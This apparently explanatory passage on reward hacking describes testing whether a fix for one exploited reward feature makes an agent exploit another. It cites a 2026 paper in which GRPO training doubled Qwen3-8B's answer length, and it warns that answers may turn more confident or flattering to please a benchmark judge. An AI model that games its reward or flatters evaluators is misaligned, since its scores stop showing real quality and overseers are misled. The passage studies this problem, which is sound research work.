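If a remedy passes the test, the model did not turn to another of the measured features for the agents tested. The same steps apply to robots, with a different list of features. For example, after removing joint speeds from Reacher's reward model, engineers would check whether the new agent uses more torque.

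In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's length remedy, the length stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. These figures come from the trained agent's own answers, so they are much better evidence than an audit of the reward model. But length and benchmark score alone can't rule out that the answers also became more confident or more flattering, particularly if the benchmark's judge also favors such answers.
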